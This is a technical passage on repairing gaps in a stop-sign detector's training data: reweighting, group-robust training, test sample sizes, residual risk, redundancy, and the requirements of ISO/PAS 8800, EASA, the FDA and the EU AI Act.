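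The sign detector's verification data also contain artificial weather, because Hawkins allows altered images where real ones are unobtainable. In one check, the chosen model maintains the required precision of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins doesn't say whether the same tools produced the training and verification images. If they did, a good result could mean only that the detector has learned those tools' version of fog. Using a different generator for the test reduces this risk, but both generators can omit the same feature, such as drops on the lens. The team should keep some real images of the condition for testing, even if that leaves fewer for training.

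### Giving rare examples more weight

If the dataset already contains some heavy rain, the team can increase its influence by giving each example a weight v in the loss:

weighted loss = (v₁ℓ₁ + … + vₙℓₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Suppose 10 of 1,000 stop-sign images show heavy rain. Giving each of the 10 a weight of 99 and the others a weight of 1 makes the two subgroups count equally. The table compares three invented models.

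| Model | Loss, other images | Loss, heavy rain | Ordinary average | Equal subgroup weights | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 | **0.119** | 1.050 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.155 | **0.375** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.50** |

Ordinary training favours model A, which does badly in rain, while equal weights favour model B, which is slightly less accurate elsewhere but much better in rain.

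Resampling has a similar effect. The developers can show each rainy image to the model 99 times as often (oversampling) or discard other images until only 10 remain (subsampling). Oversampling doesn't create new evidence, and a large network can simply memorise the ten images. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

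The 1,000 weighted images have an effective sample size of about 40. Weighting also amplifies label errors in the rainy images, so one mislabelled rainy image counts as much as 99 mislabelled images from the rest of the dataset.

Like balancing a dataset, giving classes different weights harms calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. If 1% of patients have a collapsed lung and the developers weight those patients 99 times as heavily as the others, a predicted probability of 90% corresponds to a true probability of about 8%. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 after training corrects this, unless the model is overconfident because it has memorised a few patients.

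### Training for the worst subgroup

Developers have to choose the weights in advance, and the right ones are rarely obvious. Group-robust training adjusts them as it goes. Its usual form, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the model whose worst subgroup has the lowest possible loss:

choose w to minimise max(L₁(w), …, L_G(w))

where w stands for the model's own weights and L is the average loss in each of G subgroups. In the table of invented models, this favours C. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the method to patients grouped by which medical tests they have had. The reasoning is that the frequency of each combination in old records reflects past habits of ordering tests, which may change.

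The training program keeps a weight q for each subgroup. After each batch it multiplies q by e^(ηL), where L is the subgroup's loss and η is a small number, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If images in heavy rain have a loss of 0.60, the other images have a loss of 0.15 and η is 0.1, rain's share of the weight rises from 50% to 51.1% after one batch. If the losses stayed the same for 100 batches, it would reach 98.9%. Normally the loss on rain images falls as their weight grows, and the weights settle.

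The weights may not settle at useful values if the loss in one subgroup can't fall. If rain completely hides the signs or annotators have mislabelled them, the program keeps adding weight to those images at the expense of the rest. Model C has a milder form of this problem. Compared with model B, it reduces the loss in rain by 0.10 but more than triples the loss on all the other images.

Group DRO also needs a subgroup label for every training example (*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, 2026). For the sign detector, someone would have to record the rain, fog and glare in each image. The 1,728 combinations of environmental features would be too many subgroups for 41,600 images, so the team would have to choose a few that matter most for safety.

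Simpler methods often do nearly as well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares seven methods on four public datasets: celebrity photographs (CelebA), birds against land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments). The table gives the worst-subgroup accuracy, in per cent, for five of the methods.

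| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting subgroups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling subgroups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Subsampling was also about seven times faster, because it discards most of the data. The smallest subgroup in Waterbirds has 56 images, so balancing the four subgroups leaves 224 of the original 4,795 training images. The networks had already trained on large general collections, which probably explains why so few images were enough. For a sign detector with four images of heavy rain, balancing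 two subgroups would leave eight images.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can help a simple classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin when the data include extreme values. A larger subgroup will usually contain more extreme examples, and these can push the classifier's boundary towards the smaller subgroup.

Reweighting needs more care than subsampling because developers have to stop training at the right time. Once a network has memorised every training image, all the losses are close to zero, so the weights have almost no effect.

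Just Train Twice doesn't use subgroup labels during training. Developers train a model briefly, then train a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. This can pick out rare conditions, but it also copies mislabelled examples. The method's mean was below the 76.2% that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues obtained by weighting the classes equally, which also needs no subgroup labels for training.

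All the methods needed subgroup labels in the validation set. Choosing models by average validation accuracy instead lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team that can label the weather in only some of its images should therefore start with the validation set.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when a subgroup itself changes, by altering the mix of species in the rarest Waterbirds subgroup. PDE, a competing method, had slightly higher worst-subgroup accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change. Similarly, a detector that has learned to handle rain from summer storms may fail in winter rain with a low sun, although both belong to the same "heavy rain" subgroup.

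### Choosing a repair by its cause

| Cause of the shortage | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
| The cars could have recorded the condition but didn't | Targeted collection |
| The condition is too rare or dangerous to record often | Synthetic data for training, with real images kept for testing |
| The dataset has many different examples, but they form a small share | Reweighting or subsampling |
| The same, with several labelled subgroups and no obvious choice of weights | Group-robust training |
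| A filter discarded the images, or annotators mislabelled them | Correct the filter or the labels |

The team may not be able to tell from the records whether there are too few rainy images or whether the other images merely outweigh them in training. It can find out by retraining with more weight on the rainy images and testing on real rainy images from other storms. If the detector misses fewer signs, the existing images contained useful information that ordinary training did not fully use. If only the training loss falls, the network has probably memorised the rainy images, and the team needs new ones.

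None of the four repairs removes the root cause, so the team has to correct that as well.

### Repairs that harm another subgroup

Mohamed and Huang's detectors show how a repair that changes the mix of conditions can affect performance. The table compares the detectors' average precision after training only on clear images and after training only on images with fog of one density.

| Object | Clear test: clear-trained | Clear test: fog-trained | Simulated fog: clear-trained | Simulated fog: fog-trained |
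|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.426 | 0.395 | 0.330 | 0.409 |
| Pedestrians | 0.349 | 0.300 | 0.274 | 0.337 |
| Cyclists | 0.230 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.211 |

Fog training raised the detector's scores for all three classes in simulated fog but lowered them in clear air. The drop there was 7% for vehicles and 20% for cyclists, who are far easier to injure. This stage of training included no clear images, so a team that added foggy images to its clear ones instead of replacing them would probably see a smaller drop.

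Adding synthetic data can also have mixed effects. In one *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* experiment with a laser scanner, generated data raised average precision for buses from 0.155 to 0.181 but lowered it for cars from 0.371 to 0.366. In another experiment, with cameras, adding as many synthetic clips as real ones raised a vehicle-detection score in extreme weather from 0.468 to 0.478 but lowered it over all conditions from 0.446 to 0.439. Adding half as many improved both scores. The differences are small, and *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

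Balancing a dataset by the wrong attribute can make a model worse. On CivilComments, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues discarded harmless comments until they equalled the harmful ones in number, but did not balance the subgroups within each class. Accuracy on the subgroup where the model did worst fell from 61.3% to 51.2%.

An overall score can also get worse when a repair succeeds. The detector that finds stop signs in 60% of frames in heavy rain and 97% of other frames has an overall rate of 96.26%. If reweighting changes the two rates to 80% and 96%, the overall rate falls to 95.68%. The detector then misses signs in more frames in total, but the repair may still make the car safer, because misses in rain are more likely to come in long runs. To judge whether it does, the team needs to compare how often each detector fails to detect a sign in any frame, separately for rain and dry weather.

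## Judging the risk that remains

A repaired sign detector can still be dangerous if the repair was incomplete, if it made the detector worse in other conditions, or if the dataset has gaps that nobody has found. Tests in heavy rain can measure how much of the original problem remains, and tests in dry weather can reveal side effects. A team can't design a test for a gap it hasn't thought of, so it has to judge that risk from indirect evidence.

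*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends recording residual risk either as an upper limit or as an explicit statement that no estimate is possible, and never treating a missing figure as zero. Engineers may lower the risk figure only for countermeasures they have tested, so a plan to add a second sensor next year does not change this year's figure.

### Testing the repair in heavy rain

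Suppose the team wants to show that the repaired detector misses at most 5% of stop signs in heavy rain. A miss here means the detector finds a sign in too few frames for the car to stop in time. The limit therefore applies to encounters with a sign, whereas SR1 applies to individual frames.

If the detector misses a share p of signs and the encounters are independent, the chance that it misses none of n signs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% could get through a short test by luck. The team wants the chance of such a lucky pass to be at most 5%:

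0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 encounters without a miss. "95% confidence" describes the test, which a detector this bad would pass less than one time in twenty, and a worse one even less often. It isn't the probability that a detector that has passed is good enough, which also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the test.

If the team is willing to accept one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

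0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Allowing one miss requires 93 encounters, and allowing two requires 124. A good detector is more likely to pass these longer tests. One that misses 2% of signs has a 30% chance of passing the 59-encounter test, which allows no misses, but a 55% chance of passing the 124-encounter test.

The team has to choose the test in advance. If it starts with 59 encounters but extends the test to 93 after one miss and to 124 after two, a detector that misses 5% of signs has about a 9% chance of passing. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass even more. If the team tries 20 versions that all miss 5% of signs, each on a fresh set of 59 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

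Frames can't replace encounters in this calculation, because successive frames of one sign aren't independent. At 20 frames per sign, 59 frames could come from just three signs. Signs passed in the same storm are also partly alike, and survey statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of signs per storm and r is the correlation between the results for two signs in the same storm. If there are about ten signs per storm and r is 0.2, the 59 signs are equivalent to about 21 independent encounters. A perfect score on 21 shows only that the miss rate is below about 13%.

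The team also needs rain to fall while its cars are out. If 2% of encounters with stop signs happen in heavy rain, 2,950 encounters from random driving will include 59 rainy ones on average. About half the time they will include fewer, so the team would need to plan for about 3,600 encounters to have a 95% chance of getting at least 59 in heavy rain.

For small miss rates, the number of encounters without a miss is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many:

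| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Random driving would need about 150 million stop-sign encounters to include three million in heavy rain. Test cars that together pass 1,000 stop signs a day would take roughly 410 years to reach that total. A fleet that passes a million a day would take 150 days, but the company would then be running the test on the public.

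### Side effects of the repair

More missed frames don't necessarily make the car less safe, but a repair can also increase the number of signs that the car misses entirely. Suppose retraining cuts the share of signs missed in heavy rain from 5% to 2% but raises it from 0.1% to 0.2% in all other conditions. In a million encounters with signs, 20,000 of them in heavy rain, the car misses 600 fewer signs in heavy rain and 980 more elsewhere, a net increase of 380.

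A short test would probably not reveal this. With a miss rate of 0.2%, the detector has an 89% chance of completing 59 dry encounters without a miss. A more efficient test runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and compares only the signs on which they disagree. If the new version misses 12 signs that the old one found and finds 2 that the old one missed, a split at least this bad for the new version would occur by chance alone in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons. The recordings must be new to both versions.

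False alarms need a separate check. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes the method BMW used for its first Level 3 system, warns that making a car react more reliably in one dangerous situation often makes it react wrongly during the rest of the drive. A car whose detector has learned to report faint, rain-streaked stop signs may brake for a red advertisement on a dry day, and it drives far more on dry days. The framework therefore weights each change by the risk of the situation it affects. A 10% reduction in the most dangerous situation can be worth more than a 90% reduction in a harmless one.

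### Gaps that nobody has found

Adee distinguishes ordinary lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from complete ignorance of a phenomenon, which he calls ontological uncertainty. He argues that engineers can never entirely disregard ontological uncertainty for automated cars because the cars operate in an open, changing environment. A team can only gather evidence that this uncertainty is small.

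One indication of progress is that searches stop finding new problems. The Good–Turing method uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next example will be of a new kind, and a fresh sample gives a simple upper limit on that probability. If the team fixes its list of known conditions, examines another 10,000 independent road signs and finds no unlisted condition, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 signs in 10,000 show one. A fleet that passes a million signs a day could still meet up to about 300 of these. Searches can also stop finding problems because the team keeps looking in the same places. For example, a search limited to English roads in summer won't reveal problems that appear only in a Scottish winter.

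Test data from people outside the development team provide a different check, because outsiders may think of conditions the developers missed. If an outside group lists ten dangerous conditions and the developers already have all ten, that is encouraging. But even if the ten were a random sample of all dangerous conditions, up to a quarter of those conditions could still be missing from the developers' list. The sample is unlikely to be random, because both groups have probably read the same standards and worked with the same kinds of camera. If four of the ten are new, the developers' list is clearly incomplete.

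Experience on the road covers conditions that neither group imagined, but it can miss errors, since a car that misses a sign at an empty crossing may leave no record. It also comes from a particular version of the software driving in particular places, so it may not apply to others. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to the usual single estimate of accidents per mile, because the rate may differ greatly between a sunny day and heavy rain. He estimates a separate rate for each condition, along with how often each condition occurs, and finds that the predicted risk can rise even when no accident has happened.

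In one of his invented examples, engineers expect the most dangerous of five conditions to make up 10% of the driving, but it accounts for 45 of a car's next 100 miles. The car has no accidents in those miles, so the estimated chance of an accident in that condition falls from 0.66% to 0.58% per mile. But the overall estimate rises from 0.23% to 0.30%, because the car appears to spend far more of its time in that condition. An engineer who looked only at accidents and miles would have concluded that the car had become safer.

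Popov also distinguishes a fleet's average risk from the risk of one particular car. A car in a wet region drives in heavy rain more often than the average car in the fleet, so its owner can face a higher risk than the published average. He proposes combining the accident rates learned from the whole fleet with each car's own record of where and when it drives.

### When the risk is too high

**Restricting use.** The makers can exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain. The example system in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which drives in traffic jams on German motorways, doesn't switch on in rain. If rain begins during a journey, the system prompts the driver to take over, and stops the car in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. A driverless car has no one to hand over to, so it must either keep going slowly or find a safe place to stop.

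The benefit of an exclusion depends on how reliably the car notices that it has left its domain. Popov calls noticing this a serious technical problem in itself. In the earlier example with a 5% miss rate, the detector misses 1,000 signs in rain per million encounters. If the car recognises 90% of heavy rain and stops driving in it, the detector still misses 100.

Restricting use can also raise the standard the car has to meet. If the target is to be safer than human drivers under the same conditions, a car restricted to dry weather has to beat a better record, because people have fewer accidents then. A more precise restriction may reduce availability less than a general one. In the framework's worked example, a simulation showed that much of the risk from a partly blocked lane came from the car's speed. Lowering the top speed would have made the system available too rarely, so the engineers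 limited how much faster the car could go than traffic in the next lane.

**Adding a second channel.** A map, a radar or a laser scanner may supply what the camera misses. Redundancy can also make testing much cheaper, because each channel needs only a modest reliability. In the framework's example, a car brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To avoid treating a perfect score as perfect reliability, the engineers estimate each failure probability as

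(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about one in 90,000. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, roughly 100 times as many.

A shared cause of failure can undo this gain. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 the rain is so heavy that all three sensors fail. The system's failure probability is then about 0.00011, ten times the calculated figure. The test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the mistake, because it has a 90% chance of including no such rain. In a similar example from the framework, radar and laser scanner both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background.

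Datasets can be a shared cause too. If the networks for the camera and the laser scanner both learned from recordings made in one dry summer, they are not independent, even though the sensors are of different types. The framework lists training on separate datasets as one way to support the assumption of independence, but the datasets also have to differ in what they lack. Where engineers know of a shared cause, they should estimate each channel's failure rate separately with and without it.

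**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** Hawkins's software rejects frames that are too dark or noisy, but a monitor could also flag any image unlike the training data, including conditions that nobody listed. This is difficult because unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar encounters and 1% of ordinary ones. A million encounters would then produce 95 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Stopping the car at every warning would create a new danger, so a milder response such as slowing down may be better.

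Recent work by Popov estimates how reliable a car's safety monitor, its last line of defence, has to be. His model treats accidents as the result of road hazards, such as another vehicle's sudden manoeuvre, and uses recordings of German motorway traffic to estimate how often these occur. He estimates that a car meets about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving. If the monitor fails in only one hazard in a million, and each failure causes an accident, the chance of an accident over that time is close to 80%. Overlooking a hazard for one to three seconds had much less effect. The model does not show how reliable existing monitors are. Showing that a monitor fails less than once in a million hazards would take about three million hazards without a failure.

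Field monitoring can reveal gaps that every earlier search missed. In the BMW framework's example, a team working around the clock analyses every case in which a car brings itself to a safe stop, and switches the system off on any stretch of road where such cases cluster. BMW reports that its own system is operating within expected norms but publishes no supporting figures.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) recommends continual learning from rare dangerous events, using methods that keep a model from forgetting what it has learned. The team then needs to test the retrained version separately, on 59 encounters from storms that weren't in its training data. Monitoring doesn't justify releasing a system that the team already believes is too dangerous, because it may reveal a problem only when someone is injured.

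**Not deploying.** If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, or the team can't tell whether it has, the remaining choice is not to let the detector control the car. It can still run in cars that people drive, which record its output without acting on it. This lets the team collect encounters in heavy rain, and a missed sign harms nobody unless the driver has come to rely on the system.

### Joining numbers and judgement

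Engineers build an assurance argument by dividing the main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into smaller claims until test results, analyses or records can support each one directly. They also state the assumptions that link the claims. Hawkins starts the argument as soon as he has defined the safety requirements and adds to it at each stage of development. This helps because a team that writes the whole argument after testing tends to consider only the evidence it already has.

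For the repaired detector, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Measured support | Judgement that the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 5% of stop signs in heavy rain | No misses in 59 encounters | The test storms resemble those the car will meet |
| The map supplies nearly all the signs that the detector misses | The map's failure rate at those signs | New signs and map errors aren't commoner where the detector is weak |
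| Retraining did no serious harm in dry weather | A comparison of both versions on the same recordings | The recordings include the conditions in which harm is most likely |
| Few dangerous conditions are missing from the list | No new kind in 10,000 signs | Other roads and seasons would not have changed the result |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | An estimated rate of injuries | The benefits justify the risk to those who bear it |

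The right-hand column limits how much confidence the numbers can support. Engineers who are only 80% sure that the test storms are representative can't claim 95% confidence in the detector from that test, whatever the formula gives. They should therefore record in the argument the reasons for each judgement and what would show it to be wrong. If the car enters a region with heavier storms, for example, the claim in the first row needs new evidence.

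*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) tries to keep such an argument up to date. Its argument covers an object detector in an automated parking system, with separate parts for the suitability of the data, the design and training of the network, and the test results. A formal version is meant to let software calculate confidence values and link them to evidence from operation. Popov's approach adds a supporting argument for the mathematical models, since a precise prediction is of little use if the model is bad.

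*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety cases to advanced AI, explains that developers of safety-critical systems document everything they did about residual risks, and that a designated "risk owner" either accepts what is left or commits more resources to reducing it. For the sign detector, the risk owner should be someone other than the head of the data team.

### The dispute over numerical targets

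ISO/PAS 8800 leaves it to each project to argue that its residual risk is acceptable. The BMW engineers and their co-authors want a number. Their target is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the car causes fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do under the same conditions, with a safety margin. Their illustrative figures are 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of human driving, or 1.5 per ten million hours. To show by driving alone that a car does better, a company would need about 20 million hours without a single severe injury or death. They therefore estimate the risk of each dangerous situation separately and add the results:

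injury rate = rate of the situation × P(wrong response) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where the last three terms are probabilities, each given that the previous events have occurred. Working backwards from an acceptable injury rate gives the error rate that the system may have.

An invented calculation for heavy rain shows why this is useful: without numbers, people could easily accept a detector that misses 5% of stop signs. Suppose the company allows one severe injury per billion hours from missed stop signs in heavy rain. The car meets such a sign once in 50 hours, 1% of misses lead to a collision, and 10% of collisions cause a severe injury. The permitted miss rate is then one in 20,000. A 5% miss rate is 1,000 times too high for the detector to be used alone, even if it has passed its test convincingly. The detector would be acceptable only with a backup that fails in at most one in 1,000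 of the cases where the detector misses the sign.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* also argues that even approximate calculations lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative judgments. The calculations show which situation contributes most to the risk and whether the team should improve the system or collect more data about it.

The first objection to such targets is that the sum can leave out risks. It includes only situations that somebody has listed, and according to the framework, no known method can guarantee a complete list. There is also no widely agreed way to measure software reliability statistically, so the framework relies on the processes in ISO 26262 for programming faults. The total may therefore look more complete than it is. A mistaken assumption also has a larger effect when the probabilities are small. If heavy rain disables the detector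 and its backup together, the figure of one in 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of 100 even though no test has failed.

Other critics accept the calculation but don't think a total can decide whether a system is safe enough. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* considers regulatory, legal and ethical issues as well as whether a vehicle reaches a predetermined level of safety. Comparing totals can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. If a fleet prevented 40 deaths among car occupants but caused 20 more among pedestrians, it would have a positive risk balance, but the pedestrians could reasonably object.

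Qualitative arguments share most of these weaknesses. They too omit situations that nobody listed, and a phrase such as "diverse sensors" can hide an assumption of independence. The objections therefore count more against treating the total as proof of safety than against calculating it. A company can set firm numerical limits where it can count independent encounters, set separate limits for groups such as pedestrians, and publish the assumptions behind the total. In the invented example, if the company can't show that the backup works in heavy rain, the detector's permitted miss rate stays at one in 20,000. Showing that the detector meets that limit would take about 60,000 rainy encounters without a miss, and the company should keep the car out of heavy rain until it has them.

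## What standards and laws require in cars, aviation and medicine

No law requires carmakers to follow ISO/PAS 8800, so each company decides for itself whether its sign detector satisfies the specification. Aircraft manufacturers must convince a regulator before their aircraft can carry passengers, and the makers of many diagnostic tools must do the same before selling them. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld distinguish conformance (following a standard) from compliance (meeting a legal obligation). Conformance and compliance coincide when a law adopts a standard, but this is still rare for training data because the binding laws are general and the detailed texts are voluntary or still in draft.

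### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 has 49 mandatory requirements in Clauses 7 to 15, each marked by "shall". A company must meet all of them to claim conformity, but it is not obliged to make that claim. It can ignore recommendations, marked by "should", and still conform. Clause 11 covers finding gaps, tracing their causes and specifying countermeasures, and Clause 8 covers the assurance argument that justifies the remaining risk.

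Two other voluntary texts cover the car as a whole. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for unknown dangerous scenarios as well as known ones, and set criteria, chosen by their company, for accepting the remaining risk. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves a gap in the supervision of automatic labelling. Clause 15 requires confidence in the software tools that developers use to build a model, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI. A team that labels its images with a large pretrained model therefore has to decide for itself how much checking is enough.

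ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October it registered the first two parts of a successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as projects for full International Standards. Part 1 will define the vocabulary, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning. If ISO puts the detailed requirements for training data in one of those later parts, the replacement for Clause 11 could arrive after the general requirements. A team that starts a dataset now has to work with the 2024 edition.

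Few companies seem to have a formal process for following even that edition. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 12 people for their Chalmers thesis and later held six interviews to evaluate their proposals. Conformance problems arose throughout development. Interviewees said that the burden of verification leads to shortcuts and that standards don't always fit agile development, in which teams make small, frequent changes to software.

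The thesis warns against building a system first and checking its conformance afterwards. If a team finds a dataset problem late, it may have to collect new images, retrain the model and repeat the tests, rather than just rewrite code as with ordinary software. The researchers therefore mapped selected clauses of the specification to the phases of model development, so that teams can check conformance as they work. With only twelve interviews, the researchers can't tell how common these problems are, and they didn't examine whether companies that conform build safer cars.

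### Aviation

Aviation has the most detailed public guidance on datasets. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) lists objectives for an applicant (the company seeking approval) and ways EASA expects companies to meet them. The applicant first defines the features of the operational design domain, including those that matter only to a sensor, such as camera blur caused by vibration. Specialists review the list for completeness. The applicant then writes data quality requirements, which largely overlap with the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800, and checks the data against them at every step.

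EASA suggests looking for gaps in a dataset by measuring coverage and by using principal component analysis, which compresses each data point into the two or three numbers that preserve most of the variation. Engineers plot the results and look for empty areas. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and suggests thinning dense clusters or adding examples where there are few.

This advice can conflict with representativeness, because real conditions are rarely spread evenly. The plot can also hide a rare condition. If heavy rain accounts for little of the variation in a set of images, the compression may discard it. Drawing on its research project on approving machine learning, EASA concludes that no single method is enough and that each dataset needs its own assessment, with several methods and considerable expert judgement. EASA's public report on the project, *MLEAP final deliverable*,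 proposes a grid for selecting among the methods.

When applicants assess whether their data are representative, EASA wants them to set the requirements for choosing a statistical technique before they use it, so that they don't justify the choice afterwards. Otherwise, a company whose data get conflicting ratings, as Stefani and colleagues' data did, could report only the better rating.

EASA also lists where errors enter a dataset:

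- the original source
- a sensor that differs from the one used in operation
- reliance on a single source
- the way the team samples the data
- cleaning, including the removal of supposed outliers
- annotation

The applicant must be able to trace each dataset to its source and reproduce every operation on it. These records would help a team search for the cause of a gap, but no data-management objective requires the team to find that cause, so Clause 11 is stricter on this point.

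The rules on separating data depend on how serious the consequences of a failure could be. For low-criticality applications, EASA might accept some overlap between the test data and the training and validation data. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data points with the other two sets and should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. The ban on shared data points alone would not prevent a team from putting successive frames of one landing in different sets.

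If data are missing, the applicant can collect more, alter existing examples or add synthetic ones. It can also narrow the model's operational design domain to exclude some conditions in which the aircraft flies, such as severe weather. Some requirements emerge only during development and can't be traced to a higher-level requirement. The applicant has to report these to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, which makes it harder for a data team to change the system's limits unnoticed.

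The remaining risk has to satisfy the existing certification rules. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. To show this with 95% confidence through test flights alone, a company would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would take 750 years. Engineers therefore have to rely on the design of the whole system, with backups that don't share the network's weaknesses.

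In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposed rules would initially limit how critical a function an AI system may perform, and would not let safety-related systems learn during operation. Companies would retrain models offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. They would also have to monitor performance in service.

None of these proposals is binding yet. EASA published them on 10 November 2025 as draft specifications for trustworthy AI, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026. According to Halldale, it will link the general specifications to the existing aviation rules. EASA also took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which adds reinforcement learning and systems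 that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026).

Aviation needs new standards for machine learning because its older software standards assume that engineers write down what a program must do and then check the code against it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) judges standards such as DO-178 insufficient for systems whose behaviour comes from data. A joint working group of two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, set out to write a process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. EASA expects to refine its guidance as that work progresses.

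EASA is more specific than ISO/PAS 8800 about automatic labelling. Its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities proposes that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. If an organisation relies on unverified output in safety-related work, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Under this proposal, a labelling model would probably need qualification if people checked only a sample of its labels.

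### Medical devices

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a medical device that poses a significant risk usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it describes what reviewers expect, and a company that takes a different approach has to show that the approach complies with the law.

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asks companies to describe how they collected and labelled their data and how they kept development and test data apart. The data should represent the device's intended patients, including their age, sex, race and ethnicity, and companies should report performance for relevant subgroups. Subgroup results can reveal problems that a coverage count would miss, such as the higher error rate among older patients in Bissoto and colleagues' study.

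The FDA finalised a second document, on predetermined change control plans, in December 2024. It lets a company ask for approval of future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an X-ray classifier whose training data had few images of patients with a body mass index over 40 could promise to collect more, set the sensitivity that the retrained model must reach, and specify how it will check that performance does not get worse for any other group. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

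American law also requires medical device makers to have a quality system for investigating why a product failed to meet its requirements and correcting the cause, though this mainly applies after something has gone wrong. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 calls for the search for causes earlier, when a dataset insufficiency is only potential.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties are due to take effect in phases. Article 10 sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems. Providers must examine how they collected and prepared the data, what they assumed the data would measure, and whether they have enough suitable data. They must identify gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended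 purpose.

Article 10 also covers bias, including kinds that are not dataset insufficiencies in the safety sense. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* quotes text that requires providers to examine possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. For example, a recruitment tool that misrecognises speech in some accents could breach Article 10 without endangering anyone.

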